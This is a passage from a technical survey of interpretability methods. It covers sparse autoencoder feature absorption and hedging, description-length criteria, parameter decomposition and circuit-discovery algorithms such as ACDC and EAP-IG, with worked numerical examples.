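| Fault | Cause | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Pressure for sparsity when one feature implies another | More latents or a lower L0 |
| Hedging | Squared-error loss with too few latents | Fewer latents |
| Mixing from a wrong L0 | Too few or too many active latents per input | An L0 further from the true value |

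Matryoshka SAEs use nested dictionaries to avoid absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) put the latents in a fixed order and require the first few to reconstruct each activation without the rest. They require the same of successively larger sets, each containing the previous one, up to the full dictionary. The loss sums the reconstruction errors at every size.

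In the worked example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the parent's latent p. Its squared error on child inputs is 2 if p is inactive and 1 if p is active. The lower error is a reason to keep p active on those inputs, even though a larger dictionary could reconstruct them without activating p.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial features arranged in a tree, where each child occurred only with its parent. The standard SAE absorbed the parents, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the features with little overlap. They then trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, with nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents inside. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

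| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs were also better at isolating single concepts. When the researchers removed the latents for one class of text, a classifier for that class became less accurate, and classifiers for other classes were affected less than with other SAEs. However, the Matryoshka SAEs took about 50 per cent longer to train, and their reconstruction was slightly worse. The method also doesn't ensure that separate training runs find the same features, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

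Another drawback is hedging. The innermost dictionary has few latents and must reconstruct everything, much like the one-latent SAE above, so the parent's latent picks up parts of the children. Absorption makes the parent's encoder respond less to a child, and hedging makes it respond more, so *Feature Hedging* suggests that giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss might make the two effects cancel.

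In an artificial case with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary produced nearly perfect features. On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers gave each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This scored better than both standard SAEs and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, though one measure of how well latents isolate concepts was better at higher weights. They also found cases where no single weight balanced the effects for every feature. The best weight presumably depends on how often each child occurs with its parent, which researchers don't know in advance.

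Another approach is to build the hierarchy into the SAE. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, argue that it isn't enough for a child's latent to activate only when its parent's does, and add a condition on how the two contribute to the reconstruction. Their SAEs found more parent-child pairs than earlier designs and were competitive on several standard benchmarks.

### A larger test with known features

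Most of the artificial data sets above have at most a few dozen features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a much larger one, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to trees in which a child can be active only when its parent is, and two children of the same parent are never active together. A child's activation strength also depends on its parent's. The data set also has correlations outside the trees, and some features are much more common than others. About 34 features are active on an average input.

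They recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, so that the dictionary is too small to represent every feature, as is probably the case for language models. An SAE could still get a perfect recovery score if every latent matched a different feature. They tested five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each value, and none got a perfect score. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best and their latents were the best classifiers, although they reconstructed the input poorly. This agrees with the results on Gemma-2-2B.

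Matching Pursuit SAEs had the opposite problem. They reconstructed activations well but did not learn the true features. Their more flexible encoder chooses latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the failure to small overlaps between feature directions, which the encoder can use to reduce its error. Nelson and colleagues' multistep encoder had a similar weakness on Pythia.

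The benchmark is useful mainly for ruling out designs. Its activations are exact sums of fixed directions, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails on them is unlikely to do better on a language model. But a design that succeeds might still fail on a real model whose activations don't have this form.

### Do lost parents return in larger dictionaries?

Peng and colleagues argue that parent features disappear only from dictionaries of intermediate size. For example, a family might have a parent, "pet", and two children, "dog" and "cat". With one latent for the family, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little of each child. With two, the best directions are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single latent activates for all pets. With three, the dictionary can have separate latents for "pet", "dog" and "cat".

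The third latent is useful only if the strengths of parent and child vary separately. If the strengths are fixed and every pet is a dog or a cat, two joint latents already reconstruct everything. Peng and colleagues prove a version of their recovery principle for such families under assumptions that let the strengths vary. The assumptions also allow the child to be stronger than the parent, which is when the joint dictionary failed in the worked example. They show that a large enough dictionary has latents that are active on nearly the same inputs as the parent and each child. The directions may not match exactly, since a child's latent can point along the child's direction minus some of the parent's.

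They tested the prediction on the same two embedding models as before, using texts with known word prefixes, places and species. For each category they chose the single latent that best identified it, then scored that latent on new texts. On average, recovery was best at every level of all three hierarchies in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. The prefix "a" shows the predicted loss and return. The table gives the share of texts with each longer prefix that activated the chosen "a" latent:

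| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each included some of the "a" direction. The largest SAE had a latent for "a" and others for the longer prefixes. The directions also became more distinct, as the median cosine similarity among the latents chosen for the "a" prefixes fell from 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the one with 131,072.

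But the larger SAEs could also use more latents at once. The limit was 32 active latents for SAEs with up to 4,096 latents, 64 for those with 8,192 to 32,768, and 128 for the two largest. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same limit as the largest, the drop in recovery of the "a" prefix disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. If so, the looser limit explains the parent's return in the table better than the larger dictionary does.

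This fits the finding that a lower L0 increases absorption, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim in *A is for Absorption* that changing an SAE's size or sparsity is not enough to prevent it. The embedding models in one study produce one vector for a whole text, while the Gemma SAEs in the other take an activation at every token as input, where a word and its first letter always occur together. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their theory on activations inside language models next. Until someone does, it is unclear whether a looser sparsity limit would restore lost parent features there without making the latents mix features again.

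## Measuring complexity in bits instead of counting parts

A sparsity penalty does not depend on the size of the dictionary, so it can favour an enormous one in which each latent stands for one very specific input. Counting bits discourages this, because identifying one latent out of a million takes more bits than identifying one out of a thousand.

### Two-part description length

To apply description length to an SAE, imagine a message that states the dictionary once and then lists the active latents and their strengths for each activation. Naming one of D latents takes log₂ D bits and stating its strength takes B bits, so one activation costs at most

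L0 × (B + log₂ D).

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose comparing SAEs that are equally accurate and choosing the one with the shortest message. They illustrate the formula with the language model GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions, allowing 7 bits per number:

| Code for one token | Active latents | Dictionary size | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
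| A published SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 |
| The raw activation | 768 numbers | None | 768 × 7 = 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 |

The last row is the "one-hot" extreme, which has a latent for each sequence of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. The paper gives its description length as 13,993 bits, apparently from multiplying 7 by 1,999 instead of adding them to get 2,006. With either figure, the one-hot code has the lowest possible L0 but a longer description than the SAE. The comparison slightly favours the SAE, because the SAE explains only 93 per cent of the variance and the other two codes are lossless.

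Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the bits needed to send the dictionary because they become negligible as the number of activations grows. This is reasonable for the SAE, whose dictionary adds about 0.1 bits per token over a billion tokens, but not for a dictionary that grows with the data. If a billion-token dataset had one latent for each activation, each activation's code would take only 37 bits, including 30 for the label, compared with 1,405 for the SAE. But sending the latents' directions would take another 5,376 bits per token, making the full message slightly longer than the raw activations.

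For ordinary SAEs, the formula penalizes larger dictionaries only mildly. Doubling the dictionary in the table adds one bit per active latent, so the code still gets shorter if L0 falls from 65 to 62 or less.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the criterion on images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different sizes to the same reconstruction error, rounded the activations to about 5 bits each, and calculated the description lengths. Wide SAEs with a low L0 learned latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset, and narrow ones with a high L0 learned small fragments. An SAE in between gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share. The result is encouraging, although judging strokes to be the right parts depends on how the latents look to people.

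The criterion can also prevent some splitting. Suppose features A and B are each active on 25 per cent of inputs. One dictionary has a latent for each, and another has three latents, for "A alone", "B alone" and "both". If the code treats each latent separately and uses the shortest codewords for its frequency, a latent active with probability p costs

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per input on average. The three-latent dictionary always has the lower L0, but it has the shorter description only when A and B occur together often enough:

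| Inputs with both features | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% (independent) | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.62 | 1.73 |
| 20% (correlated) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.62 | 1.29 |

Researchers have since used description length mainly to compare designs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses it to measure how concise an explanation is. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies it to dictionaries whose directions are grouped in blocks that switch on together. There are two ways to get 256 active directions from 4,096. Choosing 64 of 1,024 blocks of four takes about 341 bits, while choosing 256 separate directions takes about 1,376. The shortest descriptions came from blocks of two to four directions. *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (2026) likewise found that blocks of four did best among the sizes tested,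 at four levels of permitted error and under 216 variations of the coding assumptions.

Researchers still don't agree on what to include in the description length. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) leaves out the dictionary and measures the code by the number of active latents, which is the L0 measure again. The objective in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) counts the reconstruction error, the coefficients and each direction the dictionary uses.

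### From activations to weights

A dictionary of activations describes what a network represents, but the network's weights do the computing. Parameter decomposition applies the same idea to the weights by splitting them into components, of which the network needs only a few on any input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which works as follows:

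1. Create many components, each with its own value for every weight in the network, and train them to add up to the original weights.
2. For each input, estimate each component's effect on the output from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the weights.
3. Run the network with only the most influential components, and adjust them until the output matches the original network's.
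4. Penalise components for complexity, measured by the rank of their matrices. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction from its input and writes a single direction to its output, and a matrix of rank r is a sum of r such matrices.

The aim is to minimise the number of bits needed to describe the components active on each input. If there are C components and each unit of rank takes α bits, an active component of rank r takes log₂ C + αr bits to describe. Neither the rank nor the number of active components changes smoothly, so training uses approximations to both.

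Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One squeezes 5 features into 2 dimensions, or 40 into 10, and then reconstructs them. Each feature has its own column of weights, so each column should become a component. The method found the right directions, but its components were 7 to 11 per cent too short:

| Toy network | Cosine, attribution method | Length ratio, attribution method | Cosine, stochastic method | Length ratio, stochastic method |
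|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

A harder network uses 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, one for each input. The method found a component for every function, but some components also contained part of a second function. This partial merging was more common when the neurons were spread over two layers. The results also depended heavily on the training settings, including the number of active components, which researchers wouldn't know for a real network.

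Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed the need to choose that number. Their method has four steps:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents, possibly more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.
2. Train small networks to predict how important each subcomponent is on the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, and train the altered network to give the original output.
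4. Penalise high values of g, so that a subcomponent counts as important only if the network cannot do without it.

Switching off all the unimportant subcomponents at once would be a weaker test than step 3. Two of them might have large effects that cancel, so that switching off both changes nothing but switching off only one changes the output. Switching off random combinations, as step 3 does, can expose such pairs.

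The stochastic method recovered the columns almost exactly, as the table shows. It also passed a test for splitting, in which Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a layer that outputs its input unchanged. The method used only as many subcomponents for that layer as the layer had dimensions, although more were available. The attribution method failed on this network.

On the network with 100 functions, both methods found 100 parts in the weights leading into the neurons, but they disagreed about the weights leading out. There, the attribution method found about 100 components, while the stochastic method found 50 subcomponents that were all active together, in effect a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think the attribution method's answer was wrong because of a badly chosen number of active components. That is plausible, but they had been unsure beforehand which answer to expect,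 so this part of the test had no known mechanism to recover. The stochastic method also split the outgoing weights into roughly one subcomponent per function when they set the penalty on g too high. Results for the networks with two and three layers varied with the random seed.

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted the stochastic method to transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Their toy transformer had to find a marker earlier in a sequence and repeat the token after it. The decomposition showed the expected two steps, with a single subcomponent in five of the six attention matrices and 11 in the other. The decomposed model's outputs were nearly identical to the original's, but its first-layer attention was noticeably different.

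They also decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. Removing two rank-one pieces that were active only on Bryant's name sharply reduced the probability of "basketball" but had little effect on the golf sentence.

### How a bit count joins two subcomponents

A mechanism may need several rank-one pieces in different matrices, so someone has to decide which subcomponents belong together. In the toy networks, researchers did this by inspection. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a description length instead. For k groups of subcomponents, it is

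Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ).

Here sᵢ is the number of token positions at which group i is active, meaning that at least one of its members is important there. log₂ k is the number of bits needed to name the group, and rᵢ is its total rank. The weight α sets how heavily each unit of rank counts relative to the bits used for names. A high α favours small groups, which are easier to inspect on a single input, while a low α favours fewer groups, which makes it easier to see when different inputs use the same mechanisms.

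Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so that a name takes 10 bits. Two of them are single subcomponents, each active at 100 positions, and they are active together at 50 of these. Kept apart, they cost 200 × (10 + α) bits. Joined, they form a group of rank two that is active at 150 positions and costs 150 × (10 + 2α) bits:

| α | Kept apart | Joined | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,800 | 2,700 | One component |
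| 8 | 3,600 | 3,900 | Two components |

Lowering α from 8 to 4 therefore turns two components into one, with no change in the network or the data. The two costs are equal at α = 5. Like the paper, this calculation ignores the slightly shorter names that all other groups get when k falls to 1,023. If every group is active at 100 positions, the shorter names save about 144 bits and move the threshold from 5 to about 6.4.

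At α = 0, the shortest description puts the whole network into one group, while a very high α groups only subcomponents that are always active together. The procedure starts with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs of groups, usually the pair that saves the most bits, until one group remains. It then returns to the point where further merging stopped shortening the description.

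Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because the subcomponents were usually easy to interpret alone. The formula also covers only what is active at the same token position, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts work at different positions, as in Christensen and Smith's toy transformer.

### Results on a language model

Most of the evidence in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore concerns subcomponents before grouping. The method that produced them adds two things to stochastic decomposition. The first is an adversary that searches for the combination of unimportant subcomponents whose removal does the most damage, and training then reduces that damage. The second is a penalty on how often each subcomponent is active, to prevent a kind of merging that counting active parts does not detect.

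Two unrelated mechanisms that the network never uses on the same input can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix. The sum is active exactly when one of the two would be, so separating them doesn't reduce the number of active subcomponents. The new penalty for a subcomponent active at s positions is s log₂(1 + s). A subcomponent active at 1,000 positions has a penalty of 9,967, and splitting it into two that are active at 500 each lowers the total to 8,969. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm partly in terms of bits, since errors in a frequently used subcomponent do more damage and its numbers therefore need more bits of precision, but they chose the formula largely because it worked.

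They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, with an average of 205 active at each token position. Keeping only the active ones raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. With random partial removals, the loss was 2.84, which the original had reached after about 27 per cent. The decomposition preserves much of the model's behaviour but loses a good deal of what the model learned late in training.

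The results on splitting are stronger. As the number of available subcomponents rose eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

Some mechanisms also spanned several of the model's built-in parts. For example, several attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, attended to the previous token. A single pair of subcomponents spanning those heads accounted for much of this behaviour, and removing one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Someone counting heads would have counted this mechanism as several.

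The main weakness was that some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal. After 20 steps of searching, the adversary found removals that shifted the model's predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence. After 320 steps, the shift was 40. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) continues this line of work with rank-one components tied more closely to the activations they read and write.

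### Whether the shortest description is the mechanism

Braun and colleagues start from the principle that the shortest description of the data is the best one. When this principle is used to identify a network's mechanisms, the answer depends on at least the code, the data and the permitted error. If the principle did identify the mechanisms, the answer should not depend on these choices, because changing them leaves the network unchanged.

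Even in the example of features A and B, the bit counts depend on the code. They assume that each latent is coded separately. A code with one codeword for each combination of active latents would take 1.62 bits when A and B are independent and 1.26 when they are correlated, with any dictionary, so we could no longer use description length to choose between two latents and three. Ayonrinde and colleagues insist on separate codes because people need to understand latents one at a time. This is a sensible requirement for an explanation, but it comes from readers' needs rather than from the network.

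The same choice determines whether absorption takes fewer bits. For a parent active on 25 per cent of inputs and a child on 5 per cent, separate codes take 1.10 bits with the true dictionary and 1.01 with the joint one. A code that encodes the child only when the parent is active reduces the true dictionary's total to 0.99. However, designing that code requires already knowing the hierarchy, and a code for the joint dictionary designed with the same knowledge would also take 0.99.

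The number of components can change with the data even when every weight stays the same. In the grouping example with α = 8, the two subcomponents stay apart. In another set of texts, they might still be active 100 times each but coincide 80 times. Keeping them apart would again take 3,600 bits, but joining them would take only 3,120. Christensen and Smith also warn that when a decomposition covers only a few examples, its unused parts can take on computations that the original network never performed, and they changed the training to discourage this.

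The permitted error determines how many bits each number needs, and the GPT-2 comparison used 7. At 1 bit per number, which would be extremely crude, the raw activation would take 768 bits and the SAE's code 1,015. Researchers can also leave more subcomponents out of a decomposition as they accept more error. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing a single cut-off with a range of descriptions, from short and rough to long and accurate.

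A description can also be short for every input yet be unrelated to the mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a separate simple component for each training input, which produces the right output for that input alone. One more component, which is never active, makes the components sum to the original weights. Each input then needs only one component, but together the components amount to a lookup table. The bit count for a single input does not exclude this decomposition, but these components would fail the requirement that any combination of inactive components can be removed without changing the output.

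That requirement can't be absolute either. Inactive mechanisms in a network add small disturbances that normally average out. An adversary could remove only the mechanisms that push the output one way, making harmless noise look like a flaw in the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues propose requiring robustness to the removals that someone might realistically make when studying or editing the model. They describe the number of bits used for the weights as a stand-in for the complexity of the computation, which they have no general way to measure.

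## Searching for the smallest circuit in a network

Parameter decomposition tries to account for all of a network's weights, while circuit research starts from a single behaviour, such as repeating a word from earlier in a text. Researchers try to infer which components and connections produce the behaviour. Together these form a circuit, and researchers usually prefer the smallest one that works.

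### How circuit discovery works

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for circuits in five small language models from the Pythia family. Their procedure follows the usual steps:

1. Choose a behaviour and write inputs that call for it. Here the model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again. It should predict the sixth word next.
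2. Make a corrupted copy of each input that removes the reason for the behaviour. Here, random words replace the repeated five.
3. Treat the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. An edge joins two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one wrote.
4. Ablate an edge by replacing the activation it carries with the one from the corrupted input. Researchers also call this patching. Some use zero or an average activation instead.
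5. Drop the edge if this changes the output by less than a threshold, then go on to the next edge.
6. Score the circuit that remains.

A 2023 algorithm called ACDC automated steps 4 and 5. It compares outputs using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If C is the current circuit and e is one of its edges, ACDC drops e when

KL(full network ‖ C without e) − KL(full network ‖ C) < τ.

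The threshold τ limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, Makou and colleagues set τ to 0.00025. ACDC kept about 4 per cent of the model's 80,581 edges, and the circuit's final divergence was 0.29, more than a thousand times the threshold.

ACDC is a greedy algorithm, meaning it never restores an edge it has dropped, so its result can depend on the order in which it visits the edges. It is also slow. Finding 75 circuits took Makou and colleagues about 736 hours of GPU time.

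A later method, EAP-IG, estimates the effects of all edges at once. It scores each edge by multiplying the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of the output with respect to what the edge carries. This gradient is averaged over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Researchers then keep the edges with the highest scores. EAP-IG has the best average results on a standard benchmark, but because it scores each edge separately, the edges it selects may not connect. In the four larger Pythia models, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's recovered 2 to 15 per cent of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99 per cent for ACDC.

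Researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and comparing the output with the full network's. The result depends on what they leave intact. Many keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges that the search dropped. When Makou and colleagues did this for one set of core edges, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. In the largest model, it rose from about 12 to 97 per cent.

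A circuit can also match the network on the sampled inputs but not on very similar ones. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) tested this on small image classifiers in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. When a greedy search used only sampled inputs, between 10 and 47 per cent of the circuits it found stayed close to the network's output throughout a small region around those inputs. When the search used formal verification to check the whole region, all of the circuits stayed close, and they were only slightly larger. However, for handwritten digits, the search took about ten minutes with verification and a third of a second with sampling.

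### What "smallest" can mean

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit, using a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Component v₁ copies x₂, while v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁. Components v₄ and v₅ are each 1 when the inputs differ, and v₆ is always 0. The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1. Since v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, the output always equals x₂.

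Suppose that ablating a component sets it to 0, and that a circuit is faithful only if its output equals x₂ for every input. Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 are faithful:

| Kind of minimality | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Circuits that qualify | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | 16 | {v₁, v₆} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 8 | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
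| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 5 | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | 1 | {v₁} |

The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal but not cardinally minimal. Removing v₁ makes the output always 0, and removing only v₂ or only v₃ makes the output depend on x₁. But removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves v₁, which is sufficient on its own.

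Greedy search can remove v₆ from this network, but removing any other single component breaks the circuit, in whatever order the search tries them. The search therefore stops with five components, although one would be enough. Cancellation causes the failure here, as it did in the search for causal graphs, but that search returned too few parts rather than too many.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a greedy search always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, a property they call monotonicity. The example lacks this property, since {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} is not. For monotonic cases, they also give a way to look for the smallest circuit. It finds small groups of components and shows that every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each group, which sets a lower limit on the circuit's size. In some of their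 experiments, the greedy search reached this limit, so its circuit was as small as possible.

### Two paths to the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example where even a perfect search for the smallest circuit fails. An input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1, so Y always equals X. If ablating a component sets it to 0, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} always give the correct output, while the empty circuit is wrong whenever X is 1.

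{A} and {B} are both cardinally minimal, and each omits half of the mechanism. A preference for fewer components rules out {A, B}, the only complete circuit, and doesn't distinguish between the other two. Swapping the labels A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any score that depends only on the network and its behaviour must be equal for {A} and {B}, whether it counts components, edges or bits. The same is true of any prior that treats A and B alike.

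Only something arbitrary, such as the order of the search, can break the tie. A greedy search that tries removing A first will return {B}, and one that tries removing B first will return {A}. EAP-IG would treat them equally. If Y is the smaller of A + B and 1, then as X rises from 0 to 1, Y responds to A and B only until X reaches 0.5, so the average gradient is 0.5 for each. A researcher would keep both components or neither, unless the limit on circuit size left room for only one.

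Interventions on A and B can reveal both paths. In the table, a circuit's prediction doesn't change when someone sets a component that it leaves out:

| Input and intervention | Full network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 or 1, no intervention | Y = X | Y = X | Y = X | Y = X |
| X = 0, set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
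| X = 1, set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Setting A to 1 when X is 0 gives A the value it would have had on a different input, which researchers call an interchange intervention. Under these tests, only the larger circuit, {A, B}, matches the network every time, so a parsimony prior isn't needed to choose between the circuits.

Without interventions that separate the paths, a researcher can truthfully report that path A is sufficient, but not that path B plays no part. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the circuits that fit equally well instead of choosing one. It also points out that in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the paths.

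### Backup components

Language models contain both parallel paths and backups. Dutta and colleagues found several paths in Llama-2 7B that wrote the same answer at the same time, much like A and B. McGrath and colleagues described backups in 2023 and called the behavior the hydra effect. When they ablated an important attention head, other heads compensated by contributing more.

A small change to the two-path network shows how backups can mislead a search. Suppose B is 1 only when X is 1 and A is 0. In the intact network A always equals X, so B is always 0. Ablating A makes B copy X, so the output stays correct. {A} and {B} are therefore again both faithful one-component circuits. A greedy search that tries removing A first would return {B}, even though B contributes nothing in the intact network.

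This time the tie is easy to break, because recordings from the intact network show that only A is ever active. {A} correctly explains what normally produces the output, but it is incomplete for some purposes, such as preventing the behaviour, since disabling A alone would fail. To discover B's role, the researcher has to ablate A and watch B, or ablate both, because ablating B alone changes nothing.

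### Counting the rival circuits

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted the possible explanations of very small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They listed every possible circuit in it, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 with perfect accuracy.

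They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates, such as AND and OR. An interpretation had to match each neuron's activations to the values of a gate. They found 45,543 valid interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. XOR, for instance, can be computed as "either input but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to locate them in the network, including at least one for each. All 159 passed interchange interventions perfectly, so the kind of test that settled the two-path example can leave more than one explanation.

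As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. These counts are too low, because this experiment covered only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Each of these can be combined with all of the earlier layers, so the full network has at least that many.

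These counts overstate the difficulty for someone who prefers small circuits, because they include faithful circuits that contain smaller faithful ones. In the six-component example above, 16 circuits were faithful but only one was cardinally minimal. Still, Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether one extra node is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

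A better reason for caution is that XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so there are few inputs on which a circuit could fail. When they trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. Language models perform far more varied tasks, which may rule out more circuits, but they also have far more components that could form competing circuits.

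### Comparing with random networks

Some interpretability methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a similar failure in neuroscience. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests, it found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

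The paper recommends applying the same method to randomised copies of the network. If b out of B copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

(1 + b)/(1 + B).

Twenty randomised copies of a network are enough for a p-value just below 0.05. In one test, linear probes on the language model BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. Random layers can pass on information already present in the words.

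Makou and colleagues used a different baseline, comparing each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges from the same trained model. Every circuit did better than all 100. This is a weak test, since randomly chosen edges will often fail to connect the input to the output. Running ACDC on a randomised network would be stricter. But neither baseline could help choose between {A} and {B}, because both circuits reproduce the output perfectly.

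### Circuits that change with the examples

Replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can also change the circuit a search finds. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by voting. The method makes 1,000 random subsets of the examples, deleting each example with probability p, and searches for a circuit using each subset. It keeps a component if it appears in more than a share τ of the circuits, and rejects it if it is absent from more than a share τ. Otherwise, the method abstains and leaves the component out.

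With 99.9 per cent confidence, the components they keep or reject would stay the same after any r changes to the examples, where r is

log(1.5 − τ)/log p,

rounded down. Each change adds, removes or replaces one example. Their usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, give r = 1. They report guarantees for up to 59 changes, but by this formula that requires deleting about 99 per cent of the examples before each search.

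On three tasks with GPT-2 small, certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits while using 38 to 75 per cent fewer edges. On photographs, they were also more accurate, correctly identifying 95 per cent of images, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary circuits.

The photograph results are less impressive than they seem. The full network scored only 78 per cent, so the circuits were not reproducing its mistakes along with its correct answers. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100 per cent.

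Stability also doesn't show that a circuit is complete. In the two-path network, a search that always tries removing A first would return {B} every time, which is perfectly stable but leaves out A. If the choice varied with the examples, A and B would each appear in about half of the circuits. The vote would then leave out both, although the network needs at least one of them.

### Many circuits and perhaps one mechanism

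Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits do different things. They drew the words for their copying task from four bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition that mixed them. For each of the five models, they ran ACDC on three sets of examples per condition. In the table, overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges in either:

| Model size | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Benefit to other conditions |
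|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

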